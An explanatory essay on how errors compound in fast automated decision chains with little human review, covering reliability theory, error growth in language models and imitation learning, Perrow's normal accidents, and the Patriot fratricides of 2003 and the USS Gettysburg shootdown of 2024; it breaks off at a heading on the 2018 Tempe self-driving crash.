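# How errors compound when AI sits inside fast decision chains with little human review

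## How one mistake spreads through an automated chain

An automated decision chain is a sequence of steps that turns data into an action, with each step using the output of the one before. Such chains launch air defence missiles, steer cars, select military targets and trade shares. Language models now run them too, as agents, which are programs that pursue a task over many steps by using tools and reading the results. Many of these systems act faster than a person can check them, so a small mistake in an early step can pass through all the later ones and lead to an action, or several thousand actions, before anybody stops it. Reliability engineers, machine-learning theorists and sociologists have each tried to explain how this happens, but they disagree about how fast errors grow and whether good organisation can contain them.

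A card payment is an everyday example. The shop's terminal reads the card and sends the bank the amount, the time and the shop's location. The bank's software turns these into a fraud score and compares it with a limit, and the bank approves or declines the payment. This sequence of sensing, deciding and acting takes about a second. Suppose the terminal has the wrong country stored. The scoring software works as designed, but on a false location, and the bank declines the payment. The customer tries twice more. Three attempts within a minute, apparently from a foreign country, look more like theft than one did, so the software freezes the account, and the customer's rent payment bounces that night.

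Only one step in this chain went wrong on its own. The *step error rate* is the chance that a step goes wrong when everything before it was right, so the scoring software's result here does not count as a step error. The damage came from *compounding*, the growth of total error or harm because later steps build on earlier mistakes. The chain also lacked *human review*, a check by a person who has the power, the time and the information to stop an action. The employee who unfreezes the account the next morning has the power and the information, but acts too late to stop the freeze.

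### The product rule

The simplest model of compounding comes from wartime rocketry. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, recount that the first ten German V-1 missiles all failed, either on the launching pad or by coming down in the English Channel, although the builders had taken care to use high-quality parts. Robert Lusser, a mathematician the builders called in, worked out that if a system works only when every component works, and the components fail independently, its reliability is the product of the components' reliabilities. A chain of n independent steps that each succeed with probability p therefore succeeds with probability pⁿ.

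If steps fail independently and each succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that all steps in a 100-step chain succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, it is about 90%. For the whole chain to succeed 99% of the time, each step has to succeed about 99.99% of the time. A chain becomes more likely to fail than succeed once it reaches 69 steps at 99% each, or 693 steps at 99.9% each.

Multiplying the chances that each step goes right, given that all earlier steps did, gives the chance that every step goes right. People go wrong by using the same probability p for every step, often a figure from testing one step alone on clean inputs, and by assuming that a single wrong step always spoils the result.

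### Where real chains depart from it

Later steps sometimes correct an earlier mistake, as when a navigation program misses a turn and computes a new route. The dispute over pⁿ has been liveliest for language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) rejects the pessimistic case, in which a 1% error rate per token leaves only 37% of 100-token outputs correct. It cites a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend on anything far back, while the rest get easier to predict as context builds up. The paper therefore gives the two groups separate error rates. If nine tokens in 100 have a 1% error rate and the other 91 have almost none, about 91% of outputs are correct.

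Their paper synthesizes other people's results, and they concede that nobody has yet measured the number of key tokens and both error rates on one benchmark. They also say that when a model gets a key token wrong, the tokens after it tend to agree with the wrong one, so the result is fluent but false. A chain like that fails less often than pⁿ predicts, but its failures are harder for a reviewer to see.

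Small errors may also stay harmless up to a limit. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) assumes that a language model outputs a wrong token only when an internal error grows past a threshold. Accuracy then stays close to 100% on short problems and drops on long ones, so short tests give little warning of the drop. How errors build up in agents is unsettled. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) found that newer models adapted to their mistakes more and repeated failed actions less. Toby Ord (2025) proposed a constant chance of failure per unit of task length in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, but withdrew the idea in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Zhao (2026) has since proved, in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, that it is impossible to tell from the success curves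 behind both positions whether the chance of failure falls during a task.

An early error can also put a system in a situation its builders did not prepare it for. Imitation learning, in which a program learns a task such as driving from recordings of an expert, provides a clear example. A good driver stays in the lane, so the recordings show little driving near the edge of the road. If the program drifts there, it has few examples to copy, so it makes more mistakes and drifts further. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the gap between the program's performance and the expert's can then grow with the square of the number of steps.

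Let T be the number of steps and ε the chance that the program departs from the expert's choice in the situations the expert meets, and let the loss at each step be at most 1. The program's expected total loss is then at most the expert's plus T²ε. The first mistake can happen at any of the T steps, with a chance of about ε at each, so the chance of any mistake is at most Tε. In the worst case, every step after that also goes wrong, which adds a loss of up to T. Over 100 steps with ε at 0.1%, simply adding up the error chances gives an expected 0.1 mistakes, while the bound allows up to 10.

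Many tasks stay far below this ceiling, but Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that on some problems mistakes do grow with the square of the number of steps. They cite an example by Kääriäinen, in which a program learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item and then has to work from its own output. Kääriäinen's formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes for the same 100 steps and the same 0.1% error rate, nearly fifty times the simple sum.

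The damage from one mistake depends on how easily it can be corrected. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell write u for the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if an expert takes over immediately afterwards. Over T steps, the extra cost is then at most uTε, where ε is now the program's error rate in the situations it gets itself into. If an expert could get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If the mistake can't be repaired, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with the square of T. Their training method, DAgger, aims for the smaller bound by letting the program act, asking an expert what to do in the situations it reached, and retraining it on the answers, so an expert must be available during training.

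Foster, Block and Misra showed in 2024 that a program trained to copy an expert may do no worse on longer tasks if training minimises log-loss, a score that penalises the program for giving a low probability to what the expert did. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, accept that result for discrete choices, such as the next word or chess move. But a steering angle can take any value, and a learner never matches the expert's exactly. They show that in such cases the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system that settles down by itself after a disturbance. In one of their simulations, a conventionally trained program's errors kept growing, while applying no control at all gave errors that were larger at first but did not build up.

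Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways to limit compounding errors. Committing to short sequences of actions helped in their simulations, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops this remedy further. In theory, demonstrations that cover a wide enough spread of situations also help. For systems that are unstable by themselves, Simchowitz and colleagues proved that without such a spread, no method that learns from expert recordings alone can guarantee that errors won't grow exponentially. The 2024 result is therefore much more encouraging for chains that choose among options than for chains that steer.

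The product rule also assumes that steps fail for separate reasons. *Dependent errors* share a cause, such as the same bad record or, in an example from TU Berlin's *System Reliability*, the same power supply. A shared cause makes a plain chain more reliable than the rule predicts. PTC's *Product Rule* covers the extreme case, in which two parts in series always fail together and are therefore as reliable as one part alone. But a shared cause makes a backup less useful. If two parts are each 99% reliable, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000 when they are independent and 1 in 100 when they always fail together. Checks are a kind of backup, so they have the same weakness. A reviewer who looks up the shop's location in the same faulty record as the fraud software will confirm the freeze every time.

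In a *feedback loop*, a system's actions change the data it acts on next. With the card payment, the refusal caused the retries, and the retries raised the score. Many loops are harmless because they correct errors. When a thermostat overheats a room, for example, its thermometer reads high and the heating shuts off. Dangerous loops increase the error, as automated selling did in the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010. They also produce new data that seems to support the mistake, so checking the newest data doesn't help.

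### From the chance of an error to the size of the harm

When an automated process goes wrong, the harm is roughly the rate of wrong actions, times the loss from each, times the *time to stop*, which runs from the first wrong action until the process halts. A single mistake that keeps running can therefore do more harm than many that are stopped quickly. For example, a program that places ten bad orders a second and loses $5 on each will lose $180,000 in an hour. A clerk who makes the same mistake once a minute will lose $300 in that time. Halting the program after 30 seconds would limit its loss to $1,500.

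That calculation assumes a steady rate of bad orders. If a feedback loop doubled the rate every minute, ten minutes would produce nearly 150 times as many bad orders as the steady rate would, most of them in the last two minutes. The time to stop also includes the time it takes someone to notice the fault, and people who watch automated output often miss its errors.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose calculating the expected loss per decision as the probability that the system fails, times the probability that a failure leads to harm at the given level of automation, times the average severity of that harm. They argue that developers put most of their effort into making failures rarer and neglect the second factor, propagation. If every bad output that takes effect causes harm, propagation is the chance that a bad output takes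 effect, and a company can reduce that chance by detecting faults sooner, making the system easier to override or shortening the delay on a kill switch. They score automation from 0 to 1 on who decides, how hard the system is to override and how slowly faults come to light, and they use the worst of the three scores. Requiring human sign-off therefore does little to improve the score if nobody can detect a fault in time.

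Srivastava and Sah give the example of a lender with 1,000 loan applications a month. Failures occur in 3% of them, and each failure that does harm costs $50,000 on average. If 85% of failures go through, the expected loss is $1,275,000 a month. If human reviewers catch 85% of them, the expected loss falls to $225,000, and the review costs perhaps $100,000. These figures were chosen for illustration, and the result depends mostly on the catch rate. If reviewers caught only half the failures, the expected loss would be $750,000.

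The model looks weaker when the paper applies it to a real case, Knight Capital, a US trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. The paper works backwards from the loss to a 98% probability of failure, which treats one disaster as if it were an average. It then estimates that better oversight, including a five-minute halt, would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million, assuming 15% of failures would still have done harm. Multiplying Knight's average loss per minute by five gives about $49 million, without having to guess that percentage. By the paper's own estimates, better testing would have reduced the expected loss further, to $45 million, which fits poorly with its conclusion that Knight should have shifted resources towards controls on deployment.

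Srivastava and Sah leave testing the formula against real incidents to later work. They assume that the level of automation doesn't affect the chance of failure, but they acknowledge some doubt about this because heavy automation may have discouraged testing at Knight. They also note that an agent's failures can accumulate over many actions before anyone detects them. This raises propagation and severity together, which makes the formula harder to apply to long chains. Separating the formula's terms still helps show where a safeguard acts, but it is a poor guide to how much the safeguard is worth.

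### Tight coupling, and whether accidents are inevitable

Sociologists came to this problem by studying industrial disasters. The central work, Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), grew out of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. According to *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on Perrow's theory, four things failed there. Three had failed before, and the staff could have handled any one alone. Together the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training. Someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had the insight that saved the rest of the core.

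Perrow traced such accidents to two properties of a system. In *complex interaction*, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot see directly. In *tight coupling*, steps follow one another with no slack to intervene. PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a US health agency's summary of the book, describes a tightly coupled process as one that must finish within a certain time once it has started. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have an accident that nobody could have foreseen. Such accidents are "normal" in the sense that they are built into the system, even if they are rare. Extra safeguards may not help, because they add complexity; at Chernobyl,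 tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

Perrow also saw a dilemma about who should be in charge. A tightly coupled system needs central command because there is no time to consult, but a system with complex interactions needs judgement on the spot because only the people closest to the equipment can make sense of a strange combination of small faults. An organisation can hardly have both, and Perrow concluded that society should abandon, shrink or redesign the most dangerous systems. The theory covers fewer disasters than people might expect from its fame. The encyclopedia entry classes Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as results of large, avoidable mistakes. Coupling is the more useful half of the theory for automated decision chains, since software normally starts the next step as soon as the last one ends.

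The reply came from Berkeley, where research on "high reliability organizations" began in the mid-1980s, as Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. La Porte and Consolini's 1991 paper, which Psych Safety summarises in *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, drew on fieldwork in US air traffic control, on nuclear aircraft carriers and at a Californian power company. These organisations ran hazardous technology with far fewer failures than theory predicted. The researchers credited training, close study of near misses and a willingness to let whoever knew most at the moment take charge, which would resolve Perrow's dilemma. In a 1999 paper that Psych Safety describes in *Organizing for High Reliability*, Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld called the habit of mind behind these practices "collective mindfulness".

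Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticize both of the theories named in their title. Air traffic control is safe, they argue, because its designers deliberately loosened its coupling by dividing the sky into sectors with few points of contact and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay or divert a landing. Such cases support Perrow on coupling and offer little guidance for systems that have no slack. But they object that Perrow considered no engineering remedy except redundancy, when engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or put slack back in. This seems the stronger position, and it means that designers can partly choose how fast a chain runs.

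Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* adds that both theories start too late because they consider a system only once it is in service. In 1991 a Patriot air defence battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A timing error in the Patriot's software made its tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists had already written a patch but gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the computer for so long without a restart.

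## Air defence systems that fired on friendly aircraft: Patriot in 2003 and USS Gettysburg in 2024

A Patriot battery failed to stop a missile at Dhahran in 1991, but during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. The Patriot crews relied on a highly automated weapon that the Army had taught them to trust. A similar error occurred in December 2024, although people made the decision to fire. The US Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two American jets returning to their aircraft carrier and destroyed one.

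### How a Patriot battery comes to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, a set of launchers and a van where a small crew watches the screens. The radar scans the sky, and the computer keeps a *track* of each object it detects, which is a running record of the object's position and movement. The computer can label the track as friendly, unknown or hostile. The label is based on the object's location, speed, electronic emissions and response to an *identification friend or foe* (IFF) query, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The battery sends the query by radio, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft answers with a code. If the transponder is broken, the battery gets no answer, just as it would from an enemy missile.

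The label appears on the crew's screens as a symbol. The crew should then add information the computer lacks, such as word from headquarters about who is flying where, and judge whether the object is a valid target. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that in semi-automatic mode the system fires only if a person authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. In both modes, the crew can abort the missile in flight.

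John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in the lower sky, where traffic is heavier and misidentification is much more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. The Army changed this in 1991 because it needed Patriot to engage Iraqi Scuds, and crews working in semi-automatic mode were too slow for ballistic missiles.

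### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) traces the first error to the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder. It worked when the ground crew tested it before engine start but later failed, most likely because it lost power. Some power failures triggered no warning in the cockpit. The RAF's board of inquiry found no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any IFF query during the mission. There were procedures for flying without IFF, but the crew could follow them only if they knew about the fault.

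As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's profile of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The profile was very broad because it covered the many types of these missiles available worldwide. The board thought it should have fitted the known threat from Iraq much more closely. The Tornado's IFF transponder was not working, and the missing reply also contributed to the computer's classification.

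The battery queried the track and got no reply. The silence had the same cause as before, so it was a dependent error, even though it looked like confirmation. Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, was another way to identify the Tornado, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The board counted this as a contributory factor. However, the codes would have made no difference if the whole transponder had lost power.

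People elsewhere might have recognised the aircraft, but the battery's communications suite was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. They therefore had little to go on except a symbol that showed a missile coming straight at them and the lack of a friendly reply. The rules of engagement let them fire in self-defence, and their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

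The sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide whether to fire. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, but the difference matters because a minute might be enough to ask the neighbouring battery about a track, and ten seconds would not be. The British board thought that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

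Several simple measures would have stopped the chain of errors before anyone had to make a decision under time pressure. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF query and reply with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. Planners could also have routed returning aircraft away from the Patriot batteries.

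### The F/A-18 and the attack on a Patriot battery

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby but left the engagement computers in automatic mode. The computer could then carry out every step of an engagement except the launch.

Electromagnetic interference later produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning that the batteries should prepare to fire. But the computers were in automatic mode and now needed only a ready launcher to engage, so the first one available fired. The director had either forgotten about the automatic mode or never known about it.

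The interceptor was a PAC-3, which uses its own seeker in the last part of its flight and destroys its target by hitting it. There was no ballistic missile, and the seeker found a nearby US Navy F/A-18 instead. The interceptor hit the aircraft and killed the pilot. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had hit.

His account differs from others, including his own 2007 report, in which the computer misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. If the track was false from the start, better software for telling aircraft from missiles might not have helped, because the computer was not tracking an aircraft. The sources also differ on who fired. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 report from the Center for Naval Analyses, in which the operator approved the computer's recommendation without independently examining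 the information. Kahn and colleagues also state that in some of the incidents the battery was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot.

Hawley led the Army Research Laboratory's work on the shootdowns, and Larry Lewis, who wrote the 2019 report, had briefed the Pentagon's review, so neither version is easy to dismiss. If Lewis is right, a person could have refused but did not, whereas if Hawley is right, the person gave an order without knowing it would set off a launch. Either way, nobody checked the track against a separate source. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it believed there was enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and attributed it to hindsight.

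In a third incident, a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system and fired on it. The full official review is classified, and its public summary does not describe the steps that led to the attack. The incident does show that failures to tell friend from enemy were not limited to Patriot's software and crews.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the three incidents and identified three shortfalls. The first was the very poor performance of Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF. Many training exercises had already revealed this problem, and the board could not understand why nobody had found the will to fix it. The second was weak communication. Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Navy ships lacked the links and software to routinely share and match their tracks, although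 people assumed they did this, and a battery could be "very much alone". The third was Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software. The system ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained crews to trust it. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of war Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

The board rounds this to 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. The figure is a *base rate*, which is how common something is among everything examined. When the base rate is this low, even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a computer recognises every missile and mistakes only 0.1% of friendly flights for missiles. It will flag four friendly aircraft for each real missile, so a crew that fires at everything it flags will be wrong four times out of five. The table shows how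 the result changes with the error rate.

| Friendly flights mistaken for missiles | False targets per real missile | Share of targets that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 4 | 20% |
| 0.025% | 1 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.4 | 71% |
| 0.001% | 0.04 | 96% |

The same computer would do well in the kind of war Patriot's designers had in mind. With one friendly flight for every missile, an error rate of 0.1% would produce one false target for every 1,000 real ones. A crew could reasonably trust the system in those conditions, but trusting the same software over Iraq would be a serious mistake.

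By the same arithmetic, a missing IFF reply is weak evidence that a target is hostile. If 1% of friendly aircraft fail to answer, there are 40 silent friendly aircraft for every enemy missile. The system then has to rely mostly on flight profile to tell them apart, and a profile as broad as the one the Tornado matched is poorly suited to that.

Real error rates were much lower than 0.1%. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about 0.005%, although this leaves out any mistaken tracks that did not lead to a launch. But there were far more opportunities for error than flights, because an aircraft could pass several of the roughly 60 Patriot batteries in the region. The Defense Science Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. With two million observations, one error per million would produce two false targets.

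The Army judged Patriot's record by engagements. US Patriot units made 11, nine against ballistic missiles and two that were fratricides, or attacks on their own side. Hawley reports that this 18% fratricide rate prompted the head of the Army's air defence centre to ask for an investigation. The rate depends on the number of missiles Iraq fired as much as on the weapon. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles instead of nine, and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two shootdowns would have made a rate of about 2%.

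### Crews trained to trust the system

Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the investigation, described a Patriot crew's work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He wanted to know how the Army had reached the point where the shootdowns were almost inevitable. Hawley's team spent much of 2004 reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people and watching crews train.

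They said the problem began decades before the war. Patriot's developers had automated what they could and left operators to handle the rest. Nobody had worked out exactly what those remaining tasks were or whether people could do them. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but the developers did not fully correct this, and operators' training did not warn about it. Everybody assumed that operators would make up for the software's mistakes, but no test had checked whether they could.

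Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991 made matters worse. The Army began teaching crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. It also cut training and let crews become less experienced, and its personnel practices tended to put new people in key positions. The Army's inquiry criticised the training for drilling routines at the expense of judgement, and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

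Hawley's diagnosis is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence, or to overlook problems the automation misses. Psychologists have also produced it in laboratory experiments. It only partly explains the Tornado shootdown, because the crew had hardly any contrary evidence to disregard. The symbol, the flight path and the failed query all pointed to a missile. A more sceptical crew might have waited or called the neighbouring battery, but scepticism alone would not have shown them that the track was a Tornado. The diagnosis fits the F/A-18 shootdown better, since the Army's inquiry found that there had been contrary evidence in that case.

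Hawley also had a personal stake in the finding, because he had warned the Army in an unpublished 1992 paper about relying on the automatic mode. An officer on the Army's inquiry later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. But the British board, which had no such stake, also blamed training that taught crews to trust the system and gave them too little practice with false alarms. The Defense Science Board called for more operator control too.

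### The case for automatic fire, and what the Army changed

Hawley would keep the automatic mode because he thinks a ballistic missile engagement has too many steps, and allows too little time, for people to carry it out themselves. If many missiles arrive at once, a crew that approves each shot could be overwhelmed. Patriot's results against missiles in 2003 support this. Its batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board counted eight clear successes and one probable, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The missiles were easier to stop in some ways, since they were slower than many and did not break up in flight as the Scuds of 1991 had. They were harder to stop in others, because they had a short range and any chemical warheads had to be intercepted at high altitude.

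After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own permission for every shot. The restriction ended the run of shootdowns but gave up most of the protection the batteries were there to provide, because a ballistic missile often arrives before such a request could be answered. Hawley says the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war, and that it was lucky no more missiles came.

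The Army later made narrower changes. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. It serves the same purpose as keeping launchers on standby, which commanders had tried earlier, but an order to prepare the launchers no longer also gives permission to fire. Instructors also added incidents like those of 2003 to the training and taught operators how to question the computer's classifications.

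According to Brookings, a later Army manual allows crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of fratricide. Crews may choose either mode for ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, but they typically use automatic. This rule protects an aircraft only if the system has classified it as an aircraft. The computer had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile and the false track a ballistic missile, so both would still have fallen under the rule for missiles.

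In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software, built partly to correct the faults of 2003. Hawley found that simulated fratricides and the conditions behind them were still "all-too-frequent" in these tests. Operators needed more skill to use the new software than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017 he wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script, and that the Army had not lengthened training substantially.

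The 2006 trials also tested a new command post, the Fire Coordination Center, which would move firing decisions from two people in a van to a larger team with a wider view. Hawley compares it to the combat information center on Navy cruisers that carry Aegis, a computerised system for tracking air threats and guiding missiles. The Gettysburg is one of those cruisers.

### USS Gettysburg

In December 2024 the Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea, while Houthi forces in Yemen were attacking the ships with drones and missiles. The Navy published its investigation a year later. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) gives the official explanation: a lack of joint training, poor cohesion across the group and, on the cruiser, a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term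 for speaking up firmly when something looks wrong.

The crew's misunderstanding began well before the night of the shootdown. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned joint exercise from ten days to two. The cruiser's crew took no part in planning the air strikes of 21 December, and members of its watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return.

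Equipment faults made that ignorance harder to correct. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been deteriorating for weeks. That evening it went down for about three hours, according to Air Force Times's report on the investigation. It came back more than two hours before the shooting, so the outage cannot be the whole explanation. The ship's IFF also had several faults. At times it displayed old data, failed to show replies in Mode 5, an encrypted form of IFF, or failed to match IFF data with tracks from another network.

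The Houthis responded to the strikes sooner than the Americans had expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. This surprised the Gettysburg's captain, who called superiors to express concern. When the jets later headed back to the carrier, a helicopter was landing on the cruiser, so the crew reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar until shortly before the shots. The radar on an early-warning aircraft overhead was also faulty. The watch in the combat information center was changing, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction.

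This last gap changed what a missing IFF reply meant. An operator who knows that IFF is broken will treat a missing reply as no evidence at all, but one who thinks it is working will take it as a sign of an enemy. The Tornado's crew did not know about the fault in their IFF, and on the Gettysburg the people sending the IFF queries did not know about theirs.

The cruiser's team also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, so to them any unidentified object heading for the carrier was likely to be hostile. They first labelled the two returning Super Hornets "unknown" and then mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles like those the Houthis had been firing. Each step made the next seem reasonable, and the captain decided to fire.

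Between 23:25 and 23:26 Greenwich time on 21 December, already 22 December in the Red Sea, the Gettysburg launched a missile at each jet. The first jet's two crew members saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The second crew accelerated and watched the other missile pass one or two plane-lengths behind them. The cruiser tracked a third Super Hornet but did not fire on it.

The words "Stop shooting at us" came over the radio. At about the same time, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols where the display had shown a missile. The battle watch captain, who oversaw the fight for the admiral, did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The second missile followed the first within about a minute, so even a prompt order might have come too late to prevent that launch, but the delay left the cruiser free to fire again. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook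 fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that the investigation also found that the strike group's admiral should have stepped in to stop the second shot.

Despite the faults, the investigators found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting, and that the captain's decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent". The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed. That is hard to reconcile with passages quoted in The War Zone, where the investigators list the state of the ship's IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances behind the decision. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, and officials said the IFF problem also affected other ships.

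Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* before the Navy released its findings. Drawing on people who knew about parts of the event, Eyer writes that an operator on the Gettysburg did receive a friendly reply from the jet. The ship then reduced its radar coverage for the helicopter, and when it detected the jet again, the team labelled it a missile. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck in the software. Someone on the carrier said over the radio that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough. Eyer's account is unconfirmed, but it fits the official finding that the necessary information existed and did not reach the captain.

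Eyer also describes a safeguard that should have worked even then. Before any launch, the ship's missile system automatically sends a last IFF query, and it will not fire at a target that gives a valid friendly reply. But if the ship's software loses the reply, the safeguard does not block the launch. It depends on the same equipment as the identification it checks, so one fault can defeat both.

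### Army and Navy practice compared

A month before the Gettysburg fired, Kahn and colleagues published a comparison of how the Army uses Patriot and the Navy uses Aegis. The two systems have similar functions, including automatic track identification and a mode in which they fire unless a person intervenes, but the services chose to use these functions differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. The Navy had several qualified sailors work on identifying a track, and they could do so by hand even when the automation was on. The Navy also warned in its training documents that parts of Aegis could fail. Kahn and colleagues describe this as a bias towards the system in the Army and towards the human in the Navy.

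They do not claim that the Navy's approach prevents accidents. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a descending military one. On the Gettysburg, by contrast, the equipment gave the crew a poor picture, and the crew added mistakes of their own.

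The Gettysburg case supports the warning that human control is no guarantee, but it weakens the contrast between the services. Most of what the captain knew came through the ship's sensors, networks and staff, so the captain's judgement was hardly a separate check on them. The rule for doubtful cases was also closer to Patriot's than the contrast suggests. A 1991 Navy training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues tells crews that IFF may be faulty and that they should send aircraft to look at the contact. But if time is short and no correct reply comes, they must assume the contact is an enemy. Eyer describes a similar rule that lets a strike group under attack destroy anything it has not positively identified as friendly. Under such rules, a person treats a missing IFF reply much as the Patriot computer did in 2003.

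The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado was nearly cut off from anyone who could have corrected it, so better communications would probably have helped most. The Navy's larger team gave it an advantage, because the strike group had the right information in several places, but it still needed someone to insist on that information and someone with authority to order a halt. Adding people to the decision process solves the Patriot crew's problem of isolation but can make the Navy's problem worse, because each person may assume that somebody else has checked.

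This comparison rests on a handful of accidents, and it cannot show which practice is safer without data on how many correct decisions each service made and under what conditions. Patriot crews were also watching for ballistic missiles, which leave less time for discussion than many of the threats a cruiser faces.

More recent incidents suggest that friendly fire can also occur without a ground battery or ship in the chain. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss of three American jets in March 2026 to Kuwaiti air defences, but AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* points to a Kuwaiti fighter. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that an American aircraft shot down a US F-16 on 4 December 2026, during Iranian drone and missile attacks near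 the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected and was in good condition, and the military is still investigating how the other aircraft came to fire.

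## The self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, 2018

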